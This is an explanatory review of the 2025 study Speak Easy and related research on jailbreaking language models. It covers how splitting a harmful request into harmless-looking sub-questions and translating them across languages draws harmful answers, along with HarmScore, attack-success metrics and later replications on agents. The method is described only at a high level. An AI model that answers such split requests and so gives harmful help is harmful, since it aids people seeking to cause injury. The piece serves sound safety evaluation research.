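# Speak Easy: a 2025 study of how simple multi-step, multilingual conversations draw harmful answers from language models

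## What the study asked and how it was set up

*Speak Easy* (2025) is a study of jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get a large language model to give help its safety training should make it refuse. Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The study examines whether jailbroken answers are actually useful to an average person who wants to do harm, and whether such a person can get them through ordinary conversation. Yik Siu Chan of Brown University, Narutatsu Ri of Columbia University, and Yuxin Xiao and Marzyeh Ghassemi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted the paper online in February 2025, revised it in June, and published it in July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

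The two questions depend on each other. It hardly matters who can get jailbroken answers if they are too vague to act on, and few people could misuse useful answers if only specialists can get them.

### Refusals, and how researchers count failures

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text, from which it picks up facts, languages and skills, some of them dangerous. Safety training comes afterwards. Usually, people grade sample answers, a second model learns to predict their grades, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers that would score well. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) write in *HarmBench* that this often produces a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Companies also filter inputs and outputs, and pay testers to look for gaps before release. These measures don't delete what the model learned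 earlier, which is why a jailbreak can work. The term comes from removing a manufacturer's software restrictions from a device.

To find out how well a jailbreak works, researchers run it on a long list of harmful requests and count. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those requests for which a judge counts the model's answer as a success for the attacker. A judge, in this field, is a model or classifier that labels answers automatically in place of a human. Mazeika and colleagues write the measure as

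ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where y is the harmful behaviour, xᵢ is one of N attempts to bring it about, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for anything else. An attack that works 50 times in 200 has an ASR of 0.25.

The value of c depends on what counts as a success. In *SORRY-Bench*, a collection of test requests, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) count an answer as a success for the attacker if it contains substantial help, even when it opens with an apology, and as a refusal if it begins "Sure" but offers nothing useful. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how much text a model may write could shift the ASR by up to 30% under the simpler judging methods of earlier papers. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. ASR also records only a yes or no for each answer. Chan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge ASR and added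 a graded measure of their own, HarmScore.

### The user the authors had in mind

Much of the earlier research dealt with skilled attackers. One well-known attack, GCG, uses a model's internals to search for a string of characters to add to a request. Another, TAP, has one language model rewrite a request repeatedly until the target model complies. Both require programming skill and computing power. Chan and colleagues asked what someone without either could do with a chatbot, a translation tool and the ability to recognise a helpful answer.

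*Speak Easy* cites the case of a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. In January 2025 police there said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, as the Associated Press reported in *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). The case is a reason to ask the study's question, but it doesn't settle it, because ChatGPT may not have refused any of his requests.

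The contrast between expert attacks and simple conversation also leaves out attacks that fall in between. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that many users in *WildChat*, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations, pasted in jailbreak texts copied word for word from the internet, which takes no skill either. The user in *Speak Easy*, by contrast, needs no special text, so developers have no known wording to look out for.

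### Two older findings

The study joins two lines of earlier work, the first of which concerns language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages, put them to GPT-4 and had people label the answers. Fewer than 1% of the requests succeeded in English, compared with 79% in low-resource languages, meaning languages with little text available for training models. The 79% figure counts a request as successful if it worked in any one of four languages, and no single language did better than about 53%. Many of the answers that didn't count as successes were nonsense or missed the point.

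Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern at lower rates in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They had native speakers translate 315 requests into nine languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 14.9% of the time in low-resource languages and 4.3% in high-resource ones; GPT-4 did so 10.2% and 3.6% of the time. Both models stayed under 1% in English. They argue that a model learns its languages during the first, broad stage of training, while safety training happens mostly in English and carries over imperfectly to other languages.

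These results come from 2023 models, and newer evidence is mixed. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a testing exercise in several languages, found safeguards only slightly weaker outside English. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test built around Korean and American security risks, closed models refused more adversarial requests in Korean (65.9%) than in English (61.2%). But Korean has plenty of training text. For Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that, in most pairings of language and model, harmful requests trigger less than a tenth of the internal refusal signal that English ones do. This signal is measured inside the models and isn't a count of harmful answers, but it suggests that safeguards are still weaker in the languages with the least training text.

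The other line of work began with the finding that language models handle a complicated question better when someone breaks it into smaller ones, and users picked up the habit. Attackers can use the same method, called decomposition, to split a harmful request into several sub-questions that each look harmless, so no single message contains anything obviously wrong for a safeguard to catch. Others had already studied attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Chan and colleagues combined the two lines of work and asked how well an unskilled person could use both to get harmful answers.

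### What real conversations look like

*Speak Easy* cites chat logs to argue that multi-step and multilingual conversations are everyday habits. It notes that nearly half of the real-world logs in WildChat are in languages other than English. The source supports this, as Zhao and colleagues classed 52.94% of turns (a turn is one message and its reply) as English. The English share is lower when counted by conversation. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) gives 478,498 English transcripts out of 1,039,785, or 46%. About 41% of the conversations had more than one turn.

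WildChat is unusual, though. Zhao and colleagues collected it by offering free, anonymous access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the conversations, more than a quarter of which came from Russia and China. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of about the same size, 78% of turns are in English.

A bigger gap in the argument than the choice of dataset is that the logs don't show individual users asking one question in six languages and comparing the replies. They show that chatbots have users in many languages, but most people use only one, like a Russian speaker who writes to a chatbot in Russian. Similarly, a conversation with several turns may be just an ordinary chat. As evidence of misuse, *Speak Easy* presents two real conversations found with *WildVis* (2024), a search tool for such logs. In one, a user got harmful advice over several turns, and in the other, a user got it by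 asking in Spanish. These examples show that both habits occur in real use, but not how often they occur or whether anyone combines them.

### The procedure and the tests

The procedure, also called Speak Easy, uses software to split a harmful request into sub-questions, translate each one into several languages, put them to the model and translate the answers back into English. For each sub-question, it keeps the answer that scores best on actionability (how far it gives clear steps that a person could follow) and informativeness (how far it gives relevant, meaningful detail). It then joins the chosen answers into one reply to the original request.

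The paper illustrates the splitting with a harmless request for a tutorial on how to make a profit from homemade lemonade. The request becomes three questions: what recipe people will enjoy, what a stand costs to run, and when and where to sell for the most profit. These are ordinary questions and none of them mentions a tutorial, but the three answers joined together form one.

Chan and colleagues tested three models, all from 2024, several generations ago. GPT-4o is proprietary, and people can use it only through OpenAI's services. Qwen2-72B from Alibaba and Llama-3.3-70B from Meta are open-weight, which means that anyone can download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can also retrain such models to remove the safeguards, which gives skilled attackers another option. It adds that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to do this, and those are the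 users this study is about.

The harmful requests came from four public benchmarks, 1,620 in all:

| Benchmark | Requests used | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 200 | Single-sentence requests across a broad range of harms |
| AdvBench | 520 | Harmful instructions, the same set that Yong and colleagues translated |
| SORRY-Bench | 450 | Dozens of fine-grained topics (the current version has 440 requests on 44) |
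| MedSafetyBench | 450 | A random sample of 50 from each of nine categories of medical harm |

"Harmful" covers a wide range of requests here. SORRY-Bench includes requests for legal advice, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge some developers may be happy for a model to give. The choice of HarmBench requests also bears on the study's first question. Mazeika and colleagues wanted much of their benchmark to test for help that a person could not easily find with a search engine, so they added requests that come with a background text or an image. Chan and colleagues used the plain requests, without either, so a clear, detailed answer may still tell an attacker little that a web search would not.

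For each request, the authors compared the model's behaviour with and without Speak Easy. The main baseline was the harmful question asked once, directly, in English. They also ran GCG and TAP, both alone and combined with Speak Easy. In the standard set-up, Speak Easy split each request into three sub-questions and used six languages: two with a lot of training text, two with a moderate amount and two with little.

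Three sub-questions in six languages give eighteen answers to choose from, while a direct request gives one. This difference matters when comparing their results. Speak Easy also cut every answer off at 256 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), half the length that Mazeika and colleagues used. Since the final reply joins three answers together, it can be roughly three times as long as the reply to a direct request, which leaves more room for detail.

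### A simulated user

The conversations were automated, and people only rated the finished answers. A script asked all the questions, a commercial translation service did the translating, and two small language models chose among the answers. The authors fine-tuned each model on 27,000 pairs of answers labelled by GPT-4, one to recognise actionable answers and the other to recognise informative ones. On test pairs built from human ratings, the actionability model chose the right answer 83.5% of the time and the informativeness model 95.6%. This test was probably easy, because GPT-4 had made the weaker answers by removing steps or detail from good ones.

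Speak Easy used a script rather than real users, so it showed what a patient and systematic user could get. A real person might give up after the second language, or fail to see which of two confident answers is better. A real person could also ask the chatbot to explain an unclear step, whereas the script fixed its sub-questions at the start and never followed up on a reply.

Chan and colleagues do not say whether they sent the sub-questions for a request to the model in a single conversation or each in a new one. If they used a single conversation, the model could see the earlier questions and still failed to connect them. Otherwise, it had no earlier questions to connect, and a developer would have to compare messages across conversations to detect the pattern.

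## What makes an answer harmful: HarmScore and the case against counting successes

A jailbreak can have a high attack success rate and still give an attacker nothing useful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, raised this problem a year before *Speak Easy*. They tried to reproduce the 43% success rate that Yong and colleagues had reported for requests in Scots Gaelic, and found that GPT-4's answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

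The simplest judge is a program that searches an answer for refusal phrases such as "I cannot provide" and counts any answer without one as a success. Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overrated the answers by 0.48 on average. The HarmBench classifier, a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to label answers, overrated them by only 0.01, although it also returns just a yes or a no. Much of the inflation therefore comes from poor judges rather than from counting successes.

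Two judges can disagree widely about the answers to translated requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models. Requests in low-resource languages had a success rate of 96.0% under phrase matching, but 2.7% when a language model scored the answers using the StrongREJECT instructions. In one set of 50 answers, 31 simply translated the request back into English. Nobody had checked the stricter judge against human labels for these answers, so 2.7% may be too low, and larger models handle such languages better. Even so, the 96% rate is very weak evidence that answers like these are dangerous.

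GPT-4o judged the answers in *Speak Easy*, so phrase matching doesn't explain the study's success rates. Chan and colleagues have a broader objection to attack success rate (ASR), which is that a yes-or-no label treats a rough outline and a complete set of instructions the same, even though an ordinary person could do much more with the instructions.

### Which qualities raters associated with harm

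To find out what makes an answer harmful, Chan and colleagues tested four qualities: actionability, informativeness, coherence (whether the answer hangs together) and conciseness (whether it avoids wasted words). They took ten harmful requests with answers from HarmBench and edited the answers until each had all four qualities. GPT-4 then removed the qualities in every combination, producing 16 variants of each answer, 160 in all. Twenty students each rated 48 variants, so every variant received six ratings. They marked which qualities each variant had and rated how much harm it could do if an average person without special knowledge followed it.

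The authors then fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts one quantity from several others and shrinks the weights of the less useful ones towards zero. Informativeness had a weight of 0.45, actionability 0.11, coherence 0.01 and conciseness zero. Speak Easy relies on translation, which can produce clumsy English, but the low weight for coherence suggests that this does little to make an answer seem less harmful.

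The raters agreed only moderately about which qualities were present. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56 for actionability, 0.48 for informativeness, 0.41 for coherence and 0.21 for conciseness. Chan and colleagues call this strong agreement because every value is above zero, but a value above zero only means that the raters agreed more than they would by chance.

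The large weight for informativeness is also partly due to how the authors defined it. Their instructions to GPT-4 described an uninformative answer as vague and off-topic. Their example, for a question about explosives, was a remark that scented bath bombs are good for the skin. Raters would naturally see no harm in that. The comparison is therefore partly between answers and non-answers, which makes it weaker evidence of how much detail matters once an answer is on topic. Nearly all of the ten requests also asked for instructions or a plan. Requests for a piece of writing, such as a misleading article, might have produced different weights.

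### The formula

HarmScore combines the two qualities with the largest weights. For a request Q and an answer R, it is

HarmScore(Q, R) = 1[R ∩ S = ∅] · √(f_A(Q, R) · f_I(Q, R))

where S is a list of refusal phrases, and f_A and f_I are scores from 0 to 1 for actionability and informativeness. The first factor is 1 if the answer contains none of the phrases and 0 if it contains any, so a refusal scores zero. (The formula in the paper has ≠ in place of =, which would score the refusals and give zero to everything else. The explanation beneath it makes clear that the authors meant the opposite.)

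HarmScore is the geometric mean of an answer's actionability and informativeness scores, which is the square root of their product. An answer that scores 0.81 for actionability and 0.49 for informativeness gets 0.63, close to the plain average of 0.65. An answer that scores 0.9 and 0.1 gets only 0.3, where a plain average would give 0.5. Chan and colleagues wanted such uneven answers to score low because they think a harmful answer needs both qualities, since clear steps are no use if they are irrelevant and facts alone may leave a person with no idea what to do.

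That is a reason to multiply the two scores, but not to weight them equally, and the regression suggests that informativeness should count for more. Suppose the weights, applied as exponents, were 0.8 for informativeness and 0.2 for actionability, roughly the ratio in the regression. An answer with 0.9 for informativeness and 0.1 for actionability would then score 0.58, and one with the two scores swapped would score 0.16. HarmScore gives both of them 0.3. The regression adds its terms and HarmScore multiplies them, so the weights don't carry over exactly. Still, the authors offer no evidence for equal weights, and they warn against comparing the two scores directly because the models that produce them were trained on different kinds of data.

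Another problem is that Chan and colleagues trained HarmScore's models by the same procedure as the models that choose among Speak Easy's candidate answers, though on separate examples. Speak Easy therefore picks answers for the qualities that HarmScore measures, which gives it an advantage over a direct request.

The refusal check is cruder than the rest of the formula because it relies on phrase matching, which did badly in Souly and colleagues' comparison. A model can decline in words that aren't on the list, especially if its refusal has been translated from Zulu or Thai. Such a bare refusal would still score low, because it contains no steps and little detail. The opposite error is harder to correct, because an answer that includes a stock apology and then complies in full scores zero.

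### Agreement with human raters

To test HarmScore, Chan and colleagues drew ten requests from each of HarmBench's six categories and collected 360 answers using six methods: a direct request, GCG and TAP, each with and without Speak Easy. Twenty-seven graduate students labelled the answers as harmful or not, with three labels per answer and an agreement (kappa) of 0.622. The authors then measured how closely each automatic score correlated with the human labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

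| Category | HarmScore | GPT-4o judge | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 0.881 | 0.864 | 0.762 |
| Illegal activities | 0.780 | 0.696 | 0.666 |
| General harm | 0.695 | 0.679 | 0.615 |
| Harassment | 0.715 | 0.690 | 0.518 |
| Cybercrime | 0.761 | 0.870 | 0.650 |
| Misinformation | 0.424 | 0.501 | 0.550 |
| Overall | 0.726 | 0.723 | 0.638 |

HarmScore clearly matches human judgment better than the HarmBench classifier overall, but its lead over the GPT-4o judge is 0.003, too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. The paper's introduction states that HarmScore matches human judgment better than ASR does. This holds when the classifier is the judge for ASR, but not when GPT-4o is, as in the paper's main experiments.

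HarmScore comes first in four of the six categories and does worst on misinformation. Speak Easy offers a convincing explanation, which is that someone who asks for a misleading article wants the article itself, and an article can do harm without containing any steps to follow. Cybercrime requests often ask for a finished product too, and the GPT-4o judge is well ahead of HarmScore in that category.

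This test also provides little evidence about HarmScore's main claimed advantage, that it measures degrees of harm. The students could only choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", so their labels can show whether HarmScore separates the two groups, but are little help in judging whether an answer scored 0.8 is worse than one scored 0.5.

### Useful advice can look like harmful help

A bigger weakness is that the formula doesn't measure danger. If an answer contains no refusal phrase, HarmScore depends only on how actionable and informative it is, so good advice also scores high.

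The results for MedSafetyBench, a set of medical requests, suggest that this matters in practice. When Chan and colleagues put these requests to GPT-4o directly, the ASR was 0.073 but the average HarmScore was 0.376. No answer can score more than 1, so the 7.3% that the judge counted as successes can account for at most 0.073 of that average. At least four-fifths of it must have come from answers counted as failures. There is a similar gap for Qwen2 (ASR 0.058, HarmScore 0.321) and Llama-3.3 (ASR 0.164, HarmScore 0.416). By contrast, when GPT-4o was given the AdvBench requests directly, both figures were 0.010.

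Chan and colleagues think the judge has trouble recognising successful answers to medical requests because these requests need specialist knowledge, even though the answers are often highly actionable and informative. If they are right, ASR misses real harm that HarmScore detects.

The rival explanation is that the answers were safe. A model asked a dubious medical question may explain the proper course of action in clear, detailed steps instead of refusing or complying, and HarmScore would count that answer as harmful. This is an inference from the formula and the size of the gap, which the authors don't report. But it fits how they trained the scoring models to recognize actionable answers, using general collections of questions and answers that included Stack Exchange posts. Reading a sample of the medical answers would settle the question. The validation can't settle it because the human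 raters saw only answers to HarmBench requests.

Cai and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a way round this in *Rethinking How to Evaluate Language Model Jailbreak*. They scored an answer separately for whether it violates a safeguard, how informative it is and how truthful it is. Detailed but safe advice would then score high on informativeness and low on violation, so it would not be mistaken for a successful attack.

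### Wrong answers and the jailbreak tax

HarmScore also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. Chan and colleagues say in a footnote that they prioritize relevance over correctness, following Mazeika and colleagues. Detailed instructions that would never work can therefore score as high as instructions that would.

Jailbroken answers may well contain more errors than ordinary ones. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this without having to assess dangerous instructions. They took harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them, for instance by training them to treat mathematics as a forbidden topic. Then they applied eight jailbreaks and checked whether the answers were right. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

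tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

A model that falls from 80% correct to 60% has a tax of 25%. The calculation leaves out questions the model still refuses, so refusals don't increase the tax.

Accuracy fell by as much as 92% in mathematics, although some jailbreaks barely reduced it. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how accurate the answers were, which is further evidence that a success rate alone is a poor guide to usefulness. Two of the attacks are relevant to *Speak Easy*. Translating the question into another language reduced a Llama model's accuracy by more than 40% on the hardest competition problems, and so did TAP, one of the baselines in *Speak Easy*.

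The tax has since fallen for stronger models. Nikolić and colleagues found no improvement in larger Llama models, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that stronger models lost less among five newer ones from Anthropic, where they work. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. For each jailbreak they reported the best of ten ways of prompting the model, so a casual user might lose more. Losses were also larger on tasks that required more reasoning than on simple recall.

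Neither team tested decomposition. Splitting a request into plain, harmless-looking questions might reduce accuracy less than the jailbreaks they studied, because such questions need no disguise, but that is a guess. The two papers do suggest that HarmScore's failure to measure correctness was a more serious fault for the 2024 models in *Speak Easy* than it would be for the strongest models released since.

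### How other evaluators compare

Two later papers tested the evaluators. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a harmful answer as one with unsafe, relevant and useful content. HarmScore covers relevance and, roughly, usefulness, but not whether the content is unsafe.

The researchers paired each harmful request with four harmful answers and eight harmless ones. The harmless answers included refusals, warnings, suggestions of safer alternatives, off-topic replies and empty promises such as "Sure, here is a guide" with no guide after it. A perfect evaluator would rank all four harmful answers above the eight harmless ones for every request and score 1. The three methods based on phrase matching scored between 0 and 0.005. StrongREJECT, built by Souly and colleagues, scored 0.750, the highest of the four existing methods that prompt a language model to judge answers.

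Among existing methods, ROUGE-1 recall scored highest, at 0.823, though it only counts how many words of a sample harmful answer appear in the answer being tested. The design of the test probably helped, since a one-sentence promise can't share many words with a long sample. Unlike HarmScore, ROUGE also needs a sample answer for every request.

A GPT-4o judge with a five-point scale had one of the weaker results, 0.559, and gave answers that only repeated the request an average of 4.66 out of 5. Chan and colleagues appear to have used this judge for ASR in *Speak Easy*, since they credit theirs to the same earlier work. If so, ASR in their study may also score empty answers too highly, which makes HarmScore's tie with it less impressive.

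Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six evaluators on two sets of human-labeled answers, 730 in total. Five of the six rely on a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that differences between them would come from their scoring methods. JADES, which breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and grades the answer on each, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on one set and 95.2% on the other. StrongREJECT came second with 89.5% and 93.0%. Evaluators that asked for a single overall verdict did worse, which suggests that structured scoring helps. Both sets are only in English. The first comes from the team that created JADES, but JADES also scored highest on the second, which comes from the makers of a rival evaluator.

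Neither paper tested HarmScore. The nearest thing to a test is the performance of StrongREJECT, which has a very similar formula:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Like HarmScore, StrongREJECT gives a refusal zero and combines two graded qualities to score any other answer, although it takes their plain average. Its good results in both comparisons lend some support to HarmScore's general design. They don't support HarmScore's refusal check, because StrongREJECT uses a language model to identify refusals, and that model also counts an answer with no specific help as a refusal. Chan and colleagues cite StrongREJECT but left it out of their own validation, where it would have been the most informative comparison.

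## What the study found across models, and how well it holds up

All three models gave far more harmful answers under Speak Easy than when asked directly. These are averages over the four benchmarks, each counted equally:

| Model | ASR, direct request | ASR, Speak Easy | HarmScore, direct request | HarmScore, Speak Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.092 | 0.555 | 0.180 | 0.759 |
| Qwen2 | 0.052 | 0.356 | 0.129 | 0.664 |
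| Llama-3.3 | 0.136 | 0.362 | 0.278 | 0.605 |

Speak Easy raised the attack success rate most for GPT-4o, from about one in eleven requests to more than half. Llama-3.3 was the easiest to misuse with a direct request, and its success rate rose the least.

The paper's abstract reports average gains of 0.319 in ASR and 0.426 in HarmScore. These are averages over nine comparisons, but only three start from a direct request. The other six start from GCG or TAP, technical attacks that an unskilled user could not run. For direct requests alone, the average gains are 0.331 and 0.480, so the abstract's figures slightly understate the effect for the unskilled users the study is about.

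Speak Easy's gains vary a lot between benchmarks. On AdvBench, GPT-4o's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.010 to 0.682. On the medical requests in MedSafetyBench, Llama-3.3's ASR rose only from 0.164 to 0.204, or about 18 more successes in 450 requests, while its HarmScore rose from 0.416 to 0.751. ASR is the better measure for these requests because HarmScore also rewards safe medical advice.

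### Splitting did most of the work

To see which ingredient mattered, Chan and colleagues ran parts of the procedure separately on GPT-4o, using the 200 HarmBench requests. The ASR in each case was:

| | Whole request | Request split into sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.125 | 0.430 |
| Six languages | 0.115 | 0.560 |

Translation alone did not help, producing 23 successes compared with 25 for the direct request. Splitting the request but using only English produced 86, and adding the other languages raised that to 112.

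GPT-4o refused 81% of harmful requests sent whole, even when it received them in six languages, but only 1.5% of those split across several messages. Its safeguards usually recognised a harmful request in any of the six languages but failed when no single message contained one.

GPT-4o answered 98.5% of the split requests, but the judge counted only 56% as successes. In the rest, the combined answers were presumably too general or too harmless to fulfil the original request.

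Using multiple languages looks more important by HarmScore, which rose from 0.489 when requests were split into steps in English alone to 0.779 when all six languages were used. But Speak Easy still picked English answers most often, 39.1% of the time, whereas an even spread would give each language about 17%.

### Is the comparison fair?

Speak Easy collects eighteen answers and combines the best three, while the direct request gets one answer. More attempts can raise a success rate even if no single attempt is more dangerous. If a model gave a usable answer one time in ten, six independent tries would produce at least one usable answer 47% of the time.

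The results for GPT-4o suggest that having several answers to choose from doesn't explain the main finding. Asking the whole question in six languages gave six answers to choose from but did no better than asking once. Splitting the question in English gave only one answer per sub-question, yet it more than tripled the ASR. The extra length of the joined replies is not a good explanation either. GPT-4o's average HarmScore for direct requests on HarmBench was 0.099, which suggests that it refused most of them, and giving the model more room to write doesn't make a refusal harmful.

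Extra attempts could, however, explain much of the apparent benefit of using more languages. Going from English alone to six languages also raised the number of answers from three to eighteen. Chan and colleagues did not compare this with eighteen answers in English, so their data can't separate the effect of adding languages from the effect of making more attempts.

To test how much Speak Easy gains from selecting answers for the qualities HarmScore measures, the authors selected answers at random instead. HarmScore fell only from 0.779 to 0.723, and ASR from 0.560 to 0.495. It seems that a user who can't recognize a good answer would do nearly as well.

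That result is hard to reconcile with another. Speak Easy also tested every fixed assignment of languages to the three sub-questions, and the best had an ASR of only 0.445. Choosing at random amounts to averaging over all these assignments, so apart from luck it should do no better than the best of them. Perhaps the random choice skipped refusals, since GPT-4o's response rate was 98.5% in the random-choice test and no higher than 88.5% in any single language. If so, the random choice still benefited from extra attempts, and the test is weaker evidence than it seems.

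Two rows in the appendix appear to describe the same setting, in which GPT-4o answers three sub-questions in English only, but one gives a response rate of 0.610 and the other 0.820, a difference of 42 requests out of 200. The researchers set the models to produce their most likely answer each time, so chance should not cause a gap this large. They may have split the requests again for each test, or counted refusals differently. The success rates are nearly equal (0.430 for the English-only test, 0.435 for the best single language in the other), so the discrepancy is a reason to distrust the exact refusal figures rather than the main result.

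### Do the findings hold for newer models?

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Speak Easy on current models. The closest thing to a replication is *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026), which tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, in English and four African languages: Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. All seven models are now old.

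Only one model, DeepSeek-V3, gave harmful answers to single translated requests more than 10% of the time in any language. In conversations of several turns, the rate in English ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini. The rates in Kiswahili were lower, at 41.8% to 70.9%. GPT-4o showed the same pattern under Speak Easy, where translation alone raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly and spreading the request over several turns raised it much more.

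The high rates should be discounted somewhat because Marx and Dunaiski took their 55 conversations from a collection of jailbreaks that skilled testers had written and that had already worked on other models. An ordinary user starting from nothing would probably succeed less often.

Speak Easy also had people carry on the conversations themselves with three of the models, adapting to each reply. The average rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. Speak Easy attributes the increase to better translation, but the rate also rose in English, from 72.7% to 88.1%, where nothing needed translating. Responding to the model's replies must have helped. The study's script did not adapt to replies, so in that respect it may underestimate what a real person could get.

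Newer evidence comes from AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, built a system called STING that plays a user pursuing a harmful task in stages over several turns. They ran it on 176 prompts based on 44 harmful tasks and scored each agent by how many of the task's required actions it completed correctly. A score of 100 means that it did everything. The English results were:

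| Agent | Single prompt | STING |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 |

Harmful task completion roughly doubled for three of the five agents. The rise was smaller for GPT-5.1, and for Gemini 3 Flash it was within the margin of error. These models date from late 2025, about a year after the ones in *Speak Easy*, so the weakness clearly persisted in models newer than GPT-4o. The agents also had access to the earlier messages in each conversation and still complied with the later steps.

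STING has a worse version of Speak Easy's baseline problem. It kept the best score from up to ten strategies per prompt, each with up to ten turns, while the single prompt got one try. Cutting the limit to five strategies lowered the scores only a little (Qwen3-Next still reached 67.8). With five strategies, X-Teaming, an older multi-turn attack designed for chatbots, scored below the single prompt for every agent. So extra attempts alone are not enough to beat the single prompt, but it is unclear how much they contribute to STING's results.

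Language made no consistent difference to how easily agents could be misused. Talokar and colleagues ran STING on three of the agents in Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu, and estimated how likely each new strategy was to succeed compared with English. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu. Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu, apparently because it used its tools less well in those languages and failed to complete the task. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any of the six languages. None of them has as little training text as Zulu, so the results don't rule out a weakness in languages with that little.

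### Why the language studies disagree

In chatbots, too, plain translation is much less effective than it was in 2023, when Yong and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-4 for 79% of requests. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests (9.3%) in five other languages. Each request in the 2023 study had four chances to succeed, so the real fall is smaller than the two percentages suggest, but it is still large.

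Studies differ on whether a gap between English and low-resource languages remains in general. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations in ten languages, using the requests that Deng and colleagues had collected. Of the 61, 22 had weaker safeguards in English than in low-resource languages. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten models in 78 low-resource languages and found that translation got past the safeguards between 21.9% and 44.4% of the time, depending on the model.

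These results measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues counted every unsafe answer in each language. Migone took only requests that a model had answered safely in English and counted how many produced unsafe answers in translation, so English could never come out worse.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 requests in English and to 15 of the same 100 in another language. Of those 15 requests, 5 also failed in English and 10 did not. The first method correctly shows that English is the weaker language, at 20% against 15%. The second also correctly shows that translation got past the safeguards for 10 of the 80 requests that were safe in English, a rate of 12.5%.

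The full count is more useful to a developer who wants to know where a model is least safe. Migone's measure is closer to the situation in *Speak Easy*, where the user tries several languages and keeps whatever works. But it probably overstates the effect of translation itself, since models don't always give the same answer twice, and some of those requests would have succeeded on a second try in English.

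Zhang and colleagues counted the same model again at each of several randomness settings, so their 22 configurations represent fewer than 22 models. They include all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones, so the reversal comes mostly from a handful of models made by two companies. It does seem to be real for Grok, which gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers found that Grok had rarely misunderstood the requests in other languages.

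Migone found that nine of the ten models changed rank when he calculated the same rate in different ways, so the figures are a poor basis for comparing models. Welo Data (2026), which has a commercial interest because it sells multilingual training data, promoted a white paper of the same name in a press release that January.

Poor comprehension is another reason for the disagreement. A model that doesn't understand a request may neither refuse it nor give harmful help. According to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B, one of the three models in *Speak Easy*, refused no prompts in Yoruba, although it refused many in English. Judged by refusals, its safety would seem to have collapsed in Yoruba, but a count of harmful answers might show little wrong, because low measured harm in Yoruba often meant that a model had understood poorly. Automatic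 judges are also less reliable in such languages, as *TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak tests in seven African languages, points out.

The same Llama model shows no gap in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark in four languages including English. Its safety score was 0.64 out of 1 both in English and across all four languages. GPT-4o scored 0.56 in English and 0.57 overall. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both, while Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall. For the strongest models, asking a harmful question in another language no longer seems to be much of a threat by itself. But a perfect score on such a benchmark is little evidence that a model can handle split requests safely, and these are the greater problem in *Speak Easy*.

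### Tests of public chatbots

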